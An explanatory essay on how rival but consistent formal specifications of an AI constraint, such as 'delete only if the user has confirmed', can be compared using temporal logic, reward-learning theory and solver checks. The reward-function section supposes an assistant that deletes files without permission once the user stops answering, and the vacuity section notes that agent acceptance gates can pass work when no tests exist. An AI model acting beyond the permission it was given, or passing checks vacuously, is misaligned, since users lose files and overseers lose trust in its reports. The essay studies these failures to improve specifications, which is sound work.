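# Choosing between rival formal specifications of AI constraints when each is consistent

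## Formal specifications and why consistency does not single one out

A formal specification states how a system may behave, in a language whose sentences each have an exact meaning. Engineers use it as a contract between the people who want a system and the people who build it, and as the standard against which they prove mathematically that the finished system is correct. Constraints on AI systems, such as "do no harm" or "delete nothing without permission", can also be written formally. But the translator has to settle details that the English leaves open, and two careful people may settle them differently, producing specifications that are each free of contradiction but permit different behaviour. Choosing between these rivals is a separate problem from writing any one of them, and knowing that each is consistent helps very little.

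Writers on machine learning often use the word "specification" more widely. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses it for the whole task of conveying to a learning system what its designers want it to do. The risk is that the designers, like King Midas, get what they asked for and find that they wanted something else. A formal specification makes the request completely explicit, but the request may still not match what the designers want.

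### What counts as a formal specification

*A Specifier's Introduction to Formal Methods* (Wing, 1990) defines a formal specification language as a notation, a universe of objects, and a precise rule that fixes which objects satisfy which sentences. For a constraint on an AI system's conduct, the natural objects are sequences of events. A specification gives each possible sequence a verdict of "admitted" or "forbidden", though some specifications rank the sequences instead. Two specifications are equivalent if their verdicts agree on every possible sequence, even if they are written differently.

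Wing calls a specification unambiguous if it picks out exactly one set of objects, and consistent if that set is not empty. Every sentence of a properly defined formal language is unambiguous, so formalising a vague English rule removes the ambiguity, but the problem of choosing a formula remains. Consistency is a weak requirement, because a specification that allows only one peculiar behaviour is consistent, and so is one that allows everything.

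### Four readings of "only if the user has confirmed"

Suppose an assistant has access to a user's files, under the rule that it may delete a file only if the user has confirmed. Exactly one event happens at each step: *c*, the user confirms; *d*, the assistant deletes a file; or *n*, anything else. The string *cnd* is a history in which the user confirms, something else happens, and the assistant deletes a file.

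The standard language for rules about such histories is linear temporal logic, or LTL, which adds a few operators about time to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". LTL formulas usually describe runs that never end, but the definitions that Ulus (2026), in *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future*, gives for the operators also cover finite ones. Five symbols are enough here:

- φ → ψ: if φ holds, so does ψ. The formula is true whenever φ is false.
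- G φ ("always"): φ holds at this step and at every later one.
- Y φ ("yesterday"): there is a previous step, and φ held there.
- O φ ("once"): φ holds now or held at some earlier step.
- φ S ψ ("since"): ψ holds now or held at some earlier step, and φ has held at every step after that one, up to and including now.

With these symbols one can write three of the four candidates, that is, three of the rival specifications for the same informal rule.

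SESSION is G(d → O c), which means that at every step, if the assistant deletes, the user has confirmed at some point. One confirmation therefore permits every deletion for the rest of the session.

IMMEDIATE is G(d → Y c), which means that whenever the assistant deletes, the user must have confirmed in the step just before. Permission lapses if the assistant does not use it in the next step. A deletion at the first step violates IMMEDIATE because Y c is false when there is no previous step.

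RUN is G(d → Y(d S c)). The formula d S c is true at a step if a confirmation occurred there or earlier and every step since has been a deletion. This includes the confirmation step itself, because no steps have followed it yet. Y applies this test at the step before the deletion being checked. A confirmation therefore permits the unbroken run of deletions that follows it, and any other event ends the permission.

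COUNT treats confirmations as tickets. At every point in the history, the number of deletions so far must not exceed the number of confirmations so far. No LTL formula expresses this for sequences of every length. Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues (2022), in *A First-Order Logic Characterization of Safety and Co-Safety Languages*, recall the result that LTL has exactly the expressive power of a certain class of finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states. COUNT needs a running balance of unused tickets, and that balance can grow without limit. After enough confirmations, any machine with a fixed number of states must confuse two different balances, and it will then give the wrong verdict on some later deletion. COUNT is a perfectly exact rule all the same. It just needs a language with a counter in it. (For histories of three steps one could also simply list the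 sequences it admits.)

Of the 27 possible three-step histories, 12 satisfy all four candidates: the eight with no deletion, plus *cdc*, *cdn*, *ccd* and *ncd*. Thirteen satisfy none, since each contains a deletion with no confirmation before it. The other two satisfy some candidates but not others.

| Candidate | Formula | *cdd* | *cnd* | Three-step histories admitted (of 27) | Four-step histories admitted (of 81) |
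|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SESSION | G(d → O c) | admitted | admitted | 14 | 41 |
| IMMEDIATE | G(d → Y c) | forbidden | forbidden | 12 | 29 |
| COUNT | none in LTL | forbidden | admitted | 13 | 35 |
| RUN | G(d → Y(d S c)) | admitted | forbidden | 13 | 34 |

In *cdd*, the user confirms once and the assistant deletes two files in a row. RUN admits this because only the first deletion comes between the confirmation and the second deletion. COUNT forbids it because the first deletion used up the only ticket. In *cnd*, an unrelated event comes between the confirmation and the deletion. COUNT admits this because the ticket is still unspent, but RUN forbids it because the unrelated event has broken the run.

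IMMEDIATE is the strictest of the four candidates and SESSION is the most permissive, admitting everything that RUN or COUNT admits. RUN and COUNT admit the same number of three-step histories but not the same ones, so the number of histories a specification admits does not determine which ones it admits. All four admit the same histories of one or two steps, so agreement on short histories is weak evidence that two specifications are equivalent.

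Formulas that look different can express the same candidate. For example, ¬d W c, where W is the "weak until" operator, means that no deletion happens until a confirmation comes, and that none ever happens if no confirmation comes. It is equivalent to SESSION. *Expressiveness of Extended Bounded Response LTL* (2021) notes that past operators add no expressive power to LTL, so any formula that uses them can in principle be rewritten without them. Ulus adds the condition that the formula is evaluated from the start of the sequence. Two formulas are therefore rivals only if they admit different sets of histories.

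The choice between candidates like these four also arises outside toy examples. Software engineers keep a catalogue of patterns that recur in specifications, and one of them, "precedence", requires an enabling event before some action. In *Considering the Exceptional*, Phan, Avrunin and Clarke (2008) point out that this pattern does not require each action to have its own enabling event, which is where SESSION and COUNT differ. In their example, hospital staff must confirm that a signed consent form is present before they infuse a unit of blood. Phan and colleagues decide that every unit needs a fresh confirmation, and their automaton records whether a confirmation has occurred since the last infusion, but not how many. Applied to the file assistant, this would be a fifth reading. It agrees with COUNT on every three-step history and first differs at *ccdd*, where the user confirms twice and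 the assistant then deletes twice, which COUNT allows but the hospital's rule forbids.

Five readings is a small number by the standards of the field. *PROPEL* (Smith, Avrunin and colleagues, 2001) identifies six independent choices in a plain sentence about an elevator that closes its doors after someone pushes the button. They include whether the doors must close again if someone pushes the button again, and whether anything else may happen between the push and the closing. The six choices combine into 64 distinct formal variants.

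### The assistant that never deletes anything

One example shows that all four candidates are consistent. An assistant that never deletes a file produces only histories of *c* and *n*, and each candidate allows every such history. Checking for contradictions therefore rules out none of them.

A specification is realizable if a system can satisfy it whatever its environment does. This is a stronger requirement than consistency. Suppose we add to SESSION the requirement that the assistant must eventually delete a file. The combined specification is consistent, because some histories satisfy both SESSION and the new requirement, such as *cd* followed only by *n*. But it is not realizable, because the user controls the confirmations and may never give one, in which case the assistant has to break one or the other. Realizability is well worth checking because it catches such problems, but it does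 not separate the four candidates, because an assistant that never deletes satisfies each of them no matter what the user does.

This is because all four rules are safety properties, in the terminology that Cimatti and colleagues use, meaning that any history that breaks the rule has a finite opening stretch that proves the breach. (The term is older than AI safety and has no special connection with it.) Every safety property that LTL can express has an equivalent of the form G α, where α concerns only the present and the past, and SESSION, IMMEDIATE and RUN already have this form. That makes them convenient to enforce, since a program can check them as events arrive; *Reelay* (2026), a monitoring library, supports "once" and "since" for checks of this sort. But these particular rules prohibit only some deletions and never count an omission as a violation, so if a user confirms a deletion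 and the file is never deleted, no rule has been broken.

### How weak the consistency check is in practice

In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) describe a system they built to translate English requirements into LTL. They trained and tested it on 218,871 requirements from thirteen domains, including aerospace, robotics and medical devices, each paired with a reference formula. A language model first rewrites the requirement in a restricted English with words such as "always" and "until", and a deterministic parser turns this into a formula. A logic library called Spot then checks that the formula is satisfiable (consistent) and non-trivial, meaning that it also forbids something. If a formula fails, a repair module tries to fix it with as few edits as possible.

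On the test set, 86.2% of outputs parsed correctly and were both satisfiable and non-trivial. The abstract describes this figure as the share that is satisfiable, but satisfiability alone is easier to achieve, and 96.8% of the formulas that parsed were satisfiable. Only 27.8% of outputs were equivalent to the reference formula. Of those that were not, 71.6% passed every check. Between 52% and 58% of all outputs were therefore consistent, non-trivial and not equivalent to the reference, a range that reflects small discrepancies between the paper's tables.

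Passing the check should raise one's confidence in a formula slightly. Before any check, an output has about a 28% chance of matching its reference. If all the matching formulas pass, as they should, the chance after a pass is between 32% and 35%.

Quansah and Bonnah manually examined 100 of the errors that had slipped through. In 41%, the formula had the right parts but nested them wrongly, such as (p U q) → r where the reference had p U (q → r), with U for "until". Another 28% confused operators with similar meanings, such as "until" and its weak form, which can hold even if the awaited event never happens. These errors are as small as the differences between the four deletion rules, and none of them produces a contradiction.

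The 28% needs some care because each requirement has only one reference formula. Where the English is ambiguous, an output may differ from the reference and still be a defensible reading. The general-purpose models in the comparison are also old. With five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o matched the reference 14.7% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 15.4%, and current models might do a good deal better. A better translator would produce a larger share of correct formulas, but satisfiability still would not be a test of meaning. Quansah and Bonnah say their checks can show that a translation is not obviously wrong, but cannot show that it matches what the requirement's writer intended.

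The checks do help in training. Using their results as a reward signal raised the rate of equivalence from 18.2% to 27.8%. Quansah and Bonnah also tested other features by removing them while keeping the two-stage translation, and none of those produced as large a gain.

### Building the system right and building the right system

Engineers distinguish verification from validation with two questions that lecture slides from the University of Washington credit to the software engineer Barry Boehm. Applied to specifications, verification ("Did we build the system right?") means proving that a system satisfies a given specification, and validation ("Did we build the right system?") means checking that the specification describes what people wanted.

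Suppose engineers prove that the file assistant never violates IMMEDIATE. A user confirms a deletion, a calendar reminder pops up, and the assistant declines to delete the file because the confirmation is one step too old. The user is annoyed, with some reason, even though the proof may be flawless. Had the engineers chosen COUNT, this user would have been satisfied, but another who clicked once to clear out a folder would find that the assistant stops after one file. In both cases the assistant meets its specification. Whether that specification is the right one depends on what the user took a confirmation to cover, and the formulas don't contain that information.

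Validation can also catch mistakes that all the candidates share. Wing observes that specifiers cannot realistically foresee every situation in which a system will run, so they leave things out without noticing. Here, the three letters *c*, *d* and *n* do not record which file the user confirmed. If the user agrees to delete an old draft and the assistant deletes the finished thesis instead, the history is *cd*, and SESSION, IMMEDIATE, COUNT and RUN all allow it. Comparing the four specifications would not reveal this mistake, because they agree on this history.

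## Why texts, examples and observed behaviour leave several specifications standing

The sentence "delete only if the user has confirmed" fits SESSION, IMMEDIATE, COUNT and RUN because it leaves open how long a confirmation lasts and how many deletions it covers. Underdetermination, where the available material fits more than one candidate, also arises when an engineer infers the rule from a user's past behaviour, since many rules fit the same record. Sometimes people also want different things. If two colleagues share a folder, and one wants a click to cover a whole clear-out while the other wants a click per file, a better sentence or a longer record will clarify their disagreement but not resolve it.

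The remedy depends on which of these problems one has. A vague text needs more detail, a thin record needs different observations, and a disagreement between people needs a decision. The problems are easy to confuse in practice. For example, a log that pools the two colleagues' clicks looks just like the log of one indecisive person.

### One speed limit, 52 programs

Even a rule as seemingly clear as a speed limit can be programmed in ways that give very different results. For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Shay, Hartzog and colleagues (2013) recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and gave the data to 52 programmers. Working independently, each wrote a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets. The number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability*. A later article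 by the same four academics, *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015), put the upper end at more than 500 tickets for a one-hour trip, on a route where at most two police cars were stationed on any day.

The programmers could easily compare a car's speed with the limit, but the law did not define what counts as one offence. A car that stays over the limit for a minute produces a long series of readings. The programmer has to decide whether each reading is an offence or the whole stretch is, and whether a longer stretch is a worse offence. An officer with a speed gun doesn't have to decide this, because he takes only a reading or two. Two of the file rules differ in a similar way. RUN lets one confirmation cover an unbroken series of deletions, while COUNT counts each deletion separately.

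Most police officers let drivers exceed the speed limit by five or ten miles an hour, according to *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (Ars Technica, 2013). A program needs an exact margin, even if that margin is zero. A margin of zero may be unfair, since the test car exceeded the limit on hilly ground even with its cruise control set at the limit.

The range from none to 500 does not measure the ambiguity of the speed limit alone, because the programmers did not all have the same instructions. Shay and colleagues told one group to implement "the letter of the law" and another to implement its intent. A third group received a written specification, which a computer scientist and an attorney had checked for accuracy, along with a spoken briefing. Some of the distance between the extremes therefore comes from what the groups were told to do. (One could reply that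 the choice between letter and intent is itself something the law leaves open, and Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) presents it as a choice the programmers faced.)

Shay and colleagues report that the fuller specification reduced the differences between programs but did not eliminate them. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the American military academy. They had two weeks for the task and no legal training, so lawyers might have done better.

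### Whether legal training closes the gap

There is some evidence on this from small groups. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, had three legally trained people translate parts of the Australian Copyright Act into a formal logic of obligations and permissions. In the first week they worked alone on four exceptions to copyright infringement, and their encodings were on average 4.27% similar. At the start of the second week they met for two hours and agreed on the key terms. They then worked alone again, on different provisions, and average similarity rose to 57.64%.

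The change is large, but it is hard to say how much of it the meeting caused, because there was no comparison group. The provisions in the second week may have been easier, and the coders had had a week's practice. Similar code also does not guarantee similar verdicts. Some of the gain may be shared vocabulary, since two encodings can use different names for the same things and agree on every case, just as SESSION has an equivalent formula that looks nothing like it. Witt and colleagues found that the coders still made different interpretive choices after the meeting. They think that checking the encodings against the methods courts use to interpret statutes would resolve many of these differences, but not all, because some depend on facts that nobody can know in advance.

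In *Code-ifying the Law* (2024), Escher, Bilik and colleagues observed fifteen teams that were asked to turn an excerpt from the United States Bankruptcy Code into a tool that tells lay users how the law applies to them. Nine teams consisted only of computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. Even the mixed teams produced tools that mostly gave incorrect legal advice. The tools tended to make the law stricter than it is, and the participants did not notice these errors.

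These results reflect error as well as ambiguity. A text can allow several readings and still rule out others, and where courts have settled what a statute means, a tool that departs from that meaning is wrong. The teams' mistakes also tended towards harshness. If five engineers independently write IMMEDIATE for the file assistant, they may agree only because engineers like strict rules, so their agreement is weaker evidence of what the user wants than five independent opinions should be. There is also usually no court to correct a private rule like this.

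### Why behaviour does not fix a reward function

Watching what a competent agent does, instead of relying on the text, also leaves several specifications standing. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and a reward function assigns a number to each step. Because the totals rank whole histories, a reward function is a formal specification of the ranking kind. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, but there are always many that would.

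One family of them has a simple form. Let R be the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the discount, so that a reward one step later is worth γ times as much. Now pick any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state, and define

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that R and R′ always have the same best policy, a policy being a rule for choosing an action in each state. The reason is that the added terms cancel. Over a whole history they come to

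(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀),

which depends only on where the agent started, and the agent can do nothing about that.

This version of the file assistant has two states. In state N it has no permission, and in state P it has permission for one deletion. Asking carries a small penalty because it bothers the user, who in this example always says yes. Let γ = ½, Φ(N) = 0 and Φ(P) = 10. The last two columns give the total discounted reward from taking an action and then choosing as well as possible.

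| State and action | Next state | R | R′ | Total under R | Total under R′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N: wait | N | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| N: ask | P | −2 | 3 | **2** | **2** |
| N: delete without permission | N | −6 | −6 | −5 | −5 |
| P: delete | N | 7 | −3 | **8** | **−2** |
| P: wait | P | 0 | −5 | 4 | −6 |

Under both R and R′, the best policy is to ask in N and delete in P, and the actions in each state differ in value by the same amounts. The two functions look opposed when read step by step, because R rewards deletion and penalises asking, while R′ does the reverse.

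This kind of underdetermination does not matter when choosing a specification. R and R′ still have the same optimal policies when the environment changes, as long as the discount stays the same, so they are closer to two wordings of one specification than to rivals. An engineer may still prefer R′ because a system learns faster with it, which is why the technique is called "shaping".

Other reward functions fit the same behaviour but can lead to harm. Suppose we change R only so that deleting without permission earns +½ instead of −6. The assistant still asks first, because asking is worth 2, while deleting without permission and then acting well is worth 1½. Someone watching it work would see no difference. If the user goes on holiday and nobody answers, however, asking loses 2 points and achieves nothing. Under the original R the assistant waits, but under the altered one it starts deleting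 files without permission, because that earns ½ and waiting earns nothing. Its behaviour while the user was answering therefore gave no evidence of which reward function it had.

More varied observations can help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that usually choose the better action but act with some randomness. How often such an agent chooses a worse action indicates how much worse it takes that action to be, which one could not learn from watching a perfect agent. In a single environment, one can still add a potential to the reward without changing the agent's behaviour. But if one can watch the agent pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discounts, one can recover the reward function up to a constant. Changing the discount works because the shaping formula contains γ, so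 an adjustment that cancels at one value of γ does not cancel at another.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask what remains undetermined about a reward function even with unlimited demonstrations or comparisons between histories. They judge this ambiguity by how the engineer intends to use the reward function. If every reward function that fits the data leads to the same policy in that use, the ambiguity does not matter. The same standard seems right for specifications generally, so the choice between the remaining candidates matters only if they diverge in situations the system will encounter. How far apart two reward functions lie is a further question, and a useful one when looking for cases that distinguish them.

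### When the planner is unknown too

All of this assumes that the observer knows how the agent turns preferences into actions, which we don't know for people. A user who clicks "confirm" on every prompt to delete a file may want all the files gone, or she may want to keep most of them and be clicking out of habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, made this precise. They describe behaviour as the product of a planner, which is a procedure for turning preferences into actions, and a reward function, which holds the preferences. Three absurd pairs account for any behaviour whatever:

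- a perfect planner, with a reward for doing exactly what the person did;
- a perverse planner that always picks the worst option, with a penalty for doing exactly what the person did;
- a planner that ignores preferences and produces the behaviour anyway, with no preferences at all.

Choosing the simplest pair is not a reliable way to exclude these contrived ones if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Any program for the true planner and the true preferences can also generate the behaviour, by running the planner on the preferences. Adding a short fixed piece of code ("reward whatever this does, and maximise") turns it into the first absurd pair. The absurd pair is therefore never more than slightly longer than the true one, and it may be much shorter, because it doesn't have to separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing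 it.

The absurd pairs can reproduce the person's behaviour in every environment, so watching the person in more environments does not remove the difficulty, whereas it did for Cao and colleagues. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that one needs normative assumptions about what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake, which observation alone cannot supply.

This is less worrying than it would be if simplicity were the only thing one could appeal to. People often judge correctly what others want because they assume, for example, that others are not systematically perverse and that regret is a sign of a mistake. If a user restores a file a minute after confirming its deletion, an engineer who makes the second assumption has evidence that the confirmation was a mistake. The result shows that this inference depends on an assumption, which should be written down where others can question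 it.

### Which rule do the past cases follow?

Philosophers found similar difficulties long before anyone tried to learn a reward function. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Goodman (1955) introduced the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two predict different colours for emeralds first examined after that date.

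Goodman argued that whether "grue" is an artificial predicate, with a date built into its definition, depends on the vocabulary one starts with. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Simplicity is relative to a vocabulary, so one should also be careful about ranking formal specifications by length. LTL makes SESSION short and cannot express COUNT, but a language with built-in counters would make COUNT short as well. Goodman thought that we rightly prefer "entrenched" predicates, meaning those with a good record of past use.

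Kripke (1982), in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, imagines someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 and now works out 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she always meant "quus", which agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Her past sums fit both meanings. She cannot settle the matter by pointing to instructions she once gave herself, because the words in those instructions are open to the same doubt.

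In Goodman's puzzle, emeralds have a colour whether or not anyone guesses it, whereas Kripke's sceptic denies that there is any fact about what a speaker meant. This difference has practical consequences for the file assistant. Suppose a user has given verdicts on 25 of the 27 three-step histories, all except *cdd* and *cnd*, and our four candidates agree with all of those verdicts. The last two can be filled in four ways, which correspond exactly to SESSION, IMMEDIATE, COUNT and RUN. Asking the user about both would settle the choice for histories of that length, but not for longer ones, where COUNT and the hospital's consent rule differ.

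When the user answers further questions, she may be reporting what she meant all along, but it is at least as likely that *cdd* never crossed her mind and she is deciding on the spot. One need not accept Kripke's scepticism about addition to think that ordinary intentions don't cover every case. Where they don't, investigating the past will not uncover a verdict, and somebody has to supply one. The appeal to courts by Witt and colleagues is partly of this kind, since a court that resolves an ambiguity in a statute may be completing the statute's meaning as well as finding it.

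### Two arguments that the task is hopeless

Beyond the particular gaps described so far, two recent papers argue that gaps are unavoidable in general. Their arguments don't necessarily make it pointless to choose between candidate specifications.

In *What Is Harm? Baby Don't Hurt Me!*, Young (2025) uses information theory to argue that no specification of harm is complete. Let O be the truth about whether an act is harmful and S the system's specification. The entropy H(O) is the initial uncertainty about O, and the mutual information I(O;S) is how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young assumes that what counts as harm depends on something outside the specification, and concludes that H(O) is always greater than I(O;S), so some uncertainty always remains.

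Information theory alone implies only that I(O;S) is never greater than H(O), and the two are equal when the specification fully determines what is harmful. To rule out equality, one must assume the premise that no specification captures everything on which harm depends. That premise is plausible for "do no harm" in an open world, but less so for a rule about three-step histories, where one could list the right verdicts on a single page.

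Even if every specification is incomplete, some remove more uncertainty than others. If half of all acts are harmful, the uncertainty about whether an act is harmful, H(O), is 1 bit. Assuming errors are equally likely in both directions, a specification whose verdicts are right 90% of the time removes about 0.53 bits, and one that is right 60% of the time removes about 0.03. It would be very odd to be indifferent between them. Young himself proposes measuring a specification by I(O;S)/H(O), the share of the uncertainty it removes, and a ratio of that kind can be used to rank candidates.

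Mutual information would be a poor way to choose between specifications. A specification that admits every harmful act and forbids every harmless one scores a perfect 1, because its verdicts reveal exactly which acts are harmful. A user also cares whether the verdicts are correct and how serious each kind of error is, which mutual information doesn't measure.

Spizzirri (2025) argues in *The Specification Trap* that optimising a system towards a formal statement of values, whether a reward function, a set of written principles or a learned model of preferences, cannot by itself keep the system aligned as it becomes more capable, more autonomous and further removed from familiar conditions. He bases this on three premises: that facts about behaviour do not entail conclusions about what ought to be done, as Hume held; that human values are plural and have no common measure, as Isaiah Berlin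 held; and that any encoding of values will be a poor fit for some of the future situations that advanced AI creates.

One can accept all three points and still rank candidates. If behaviour alone does not entail a norm, an engineer can add one explicitly, such as that users may decide what happens to their own files, and then ask which candidate serves it best. If values have no common measure, a complete ranking may be impossible, but a partial one is not. A candidate that both loses more wanted files and interrupts the user more often than another is worse, however one weighs files against interruptions. The poor fit with future situations is a good reason to revisit a choice later, but not to choose at random now.

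One specification can be better than another even if none is complete, as the toy example shows. SESSION and a rule that permits every deletion both let the assistant delete the thesis when the user meant the draft, but the permissive rule also lets it delete files when nobody has confirmed anything. SESSION therefore avoids some of the permissive rule's errors and, provided the user never wants an unconfirmed deletion, adds none. COUNT and RUN are harder to rank because each can be wrong where the other is right. Ranking them requires knowing how often those cases come up and how much each mistake harms the user.

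## Finding the cases on which the candidates disagree

It is easy to tell COUNT and RUN apart by hand, because there are only 27 three-step histories and the two rules differ on two of them. A rule that depends on forty yes-or-no conditions has about a trillion possible inputs. Nobody can read through those, so an engineer needs a procedure that leads directly to the disagreements:

1. Put all the candidates into one vocabulary.
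2. Check each candidate alone for contradiction, realizability and vacuity.
3. Test each pair for equivalence, and for one being stricter than the other.
4. Have a solver search for cases that exactly one of the two admits.
5. Reduce those cases to minimal patterns.
6. Turn the patterns into concrete scenarios that a person can judge.

The solver in step 4 is a SAT or SMT solver, a program that either finds values that make a logical formula true or proves that none exist.

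### One vocabulary for all the candidates

The four file rules share the letters *c*, *d* and *n*. Suppose another engineer proposes PER-FILE, under which the assistant may delete a file only if the user has confirmed that file's deletion. Her histories record which file each event concerns, so she distinguishes *c₁d₁* from *c₁d₂*. Both are *cd* in the old vocabulary, and PER-FILE does not classify *cd* one way, because it allows *c₁d₁* and forbids *c₁d₂*.

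The remedy is to restate the four older rules in the finer vocabulary, where the subscripts don't affect what they allow. A solver can then find *c₁d₂*, which all four allow and PER-FILE forbids. If file 1 is the old draft and file 2 is the thesis, *c₁d₂* is the mistake that comparing the original four rules could not reveal.

Sometimes no finer vocabulary is available. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) compare encodings of the same law by different language models. Because one model may split a legal concept into three conditions where another uses two, Vernie and Grabmair use a coarser vocabulary, comparing two encodings only down to the level at which their concepts still correspond. This method cannot detect disagreements below that level.

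### Candidates that fail on their own

SESSION, IMMEDIATE, COUNT and RUN are all consistent and realizable, but a new proposal may not be, so it has to pass both checks first.

Vacuity is harder to notice. A rule is vacuously satisfied if it holds only because the condition it regulates never arises. The usual example, also found in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), is "every request is eventually acknowledged", which is true of any system that never produces a request. An assistant that never deletes files satisfies the four file rules vacuously.

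A specification can also have this defect before there is a system to check. Suppose an engineer means to write IMMEDIATE but leaves out the "yesterday" operator, producing G(d → c). Exactly one event happens at each step, so a deletion can never coincide with a confirmation, and the formula forbids every deletion. The formula is still consistent, and it is realizable because an assistant that does nothing satisfies it. It also passes the non-triviality check in Quansah and Bonnah's pipeline, because it forbids something.

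One can catch such errors by replacing the part after the arrow with "false" and checking whether the rule still admits the same histories. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) notes that if the request never happens in a history, any formula can replace the acknowledgement and the rule still holds. Here, G(d → c) admits exactly the same histories as G(d → false), so the confirmation has no effect on which histories the rule admits. The real IMMEDIATE passes this test, since it admits *cd* and G(d → false) does not.

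*Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that commercial model checkers, which test whether a system satisfies a temporal formula, now routinely look for vacuity. It adds that no such check exists for the hand-written gates that decide whether to accept an AI agent's work. For example, a gate that accepts code when no test fails will also accept it when there are no tests.

### Equivalent, stricter or neither

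To compare candidates A and B, the solver checks whether there is a case that A allows and B forbids, and whether there is a case that B allows and A forbids. If neither exists, A and B are equivalent. If only the second exists, A is stricter than B. If both exist, neither candidate is stricter than the other.

| A | B | Admitted only by A | Admitted only by B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMMEDIATE | COUNT | none | *cnd* | A is stricter |
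| IMMEDIATE | RUN | none | *cdd* | A is stricter |
| COUNT | SESSION | none | *cdd* | A is stricter |
| RUN | SESSION | none | *cnd* | A is stricter |
| COUNT | RUN | *cnd* | *cdd* | neither |

If one candidate is stricter than another, choosing between them means asking whether the extra behaviour the looser one allows is acceptable. COUNT and RUN each allow behaviour that the other forbids, so there are two such questions, and the answers may favour different candidates.

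Engineers already run these tests on permission rules. Cedar is a language for stating who may do what in a piece of software, and its designers restricted it so that a solver can analyse any policy written in it. *Cedar* (2024) describes a tool that builds a formula that is true if one set of policies allows some request and the other doesn't. If the solver finds such a request, the engineer sees it. If the solver proves that there is none, the two sets are certain to authorise the same requests (*How We Built Cedar*, 2024). *AutoCedar* (2026) uses the same method to test whether one policy is stricter than another, and contrasts it with ordinary testing, which compares policies only on the requests in a finite test suite.

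Finite test suites can easily miss the cases on which two specifications disagree. In *Counting by the Book*, Horowitz (2026) formalised Alaska's rules for ranked-choice elections, in which the candidate with the fewest votes drops out and each of their ballots moves to the voter's next choice. Some voters give two candidates the same ranking. Under a reading Horowitz calls Stop, a double ranking ends the ballot only if the count reaches it while one of the two is still in the race. Under Truncate, nothing at or below the double ranking ever counts. She proved in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, that every vote that counts under Truncate also counts under Stop, and that some votes count only under Stop.

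Stop and Truncate treat one ballot from 2022 differently. The voter ranked Begich first, Bye and a write-in candidate joint second, and Palin third. After Bye and then Begich were eliminated, Stop gives the vote to Palin, while Truncate discards it.

Horowitz then compared two complete readings of the rules over 115 contests. One was her interpretation of the statute, and the other reproduced the published results. They differed on 75 ballot records in ten contests but produced the same winner in every contest, so comparing only the winners would not have revealed the disagreement.

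Sampling ballots would not have helped much either. Of the 75 differences, 72 came from voters who had ranked the same person more than once, but 34,836 records contained such repeated rankings. A reviewer would have to examine about 480 of those records, on average, to find one disagreement. Rare cases can still decide an election, as in Oakland in 2022, when a configuration error affecting one class of mismarked ballots led to the wrong candidate being declared the winner of a school board seat.

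### What *ccdd* shows about bounded checks

The entries marked "none" in the table cover histories of every length, so listing short histories could not have established them. A short proof is enough for the first row. If an assistant obeys IMMEDIATE, a confirmation comes directly before each deletion, and no two deletions share one. The deletions can therefore never outnumber the confirmations, so the assistant also obeys COUNT.

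A plausible conjecture can mislead designers if they don't prove it. Suppose they want the assistant to obey both COUNT and RUN. LTL cannot express COUNT, so they would like an LTL formula that gives the same verdicts as the combined rule. They compare IMMEDIATE with the combined rule on all 39 histories of one, two or three steps, find that the verdicts always match, and adopt IMMEDIATE.

The first counterexample is *ccdd*. COUNT admits it because there are two confirmations for two deletions, and RUN admits it because nothing interrupts the deletions. IMMEDIATE forbids it because the event before the second deletion is another deletion. RUN and IMMEDIATE differ on only this one of the 81 four-step histories, but it is an ordinary case in which a user confirms two deletions and then waits for the assistant to carry them out. Under IMMEDIATE, the assistant stops after deleting the first file.

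Up to three steps, SESSION admits exactly the histories that COUNT, RUN or both admit. At four steps, it also admits *cdnd* and *cndd*, which COUNT and RUN both forbid.

A bounded check therefore proves nothing about longer cases unless there is reason to think that any difference must appear within the bound. There is such a reason for SESSION, IMMEDIATE and RUN, because a machine with three internal states can enforce any one of them. (For IMMEDIATE, the states are "the last event was a confirmation", "it was something else" and "the rule is broken".) Two such machines running side by side have at most nine combinations of states. The shortest route to a combination in which they disagree never visits the same combination twice, so it takes at most eight steps. If two of these rules agreed on all 9,840 histories of up to eight steps, that would prove them equivalent. This argument doesn't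 apply to COUNT, which has no fixed number of states.

### From cases to minimal patterns

COUNT and RUN disagree on nine of the four-step histories. Four of these satisfy only RUN: *cddc*, *cddd*, *cddn* and *ncdd*. The last event makes no difference in the first three, so the single pattern *cdd* followed by any event covers them. With longer histories or more conditions, such patterns make the list very much shorter.

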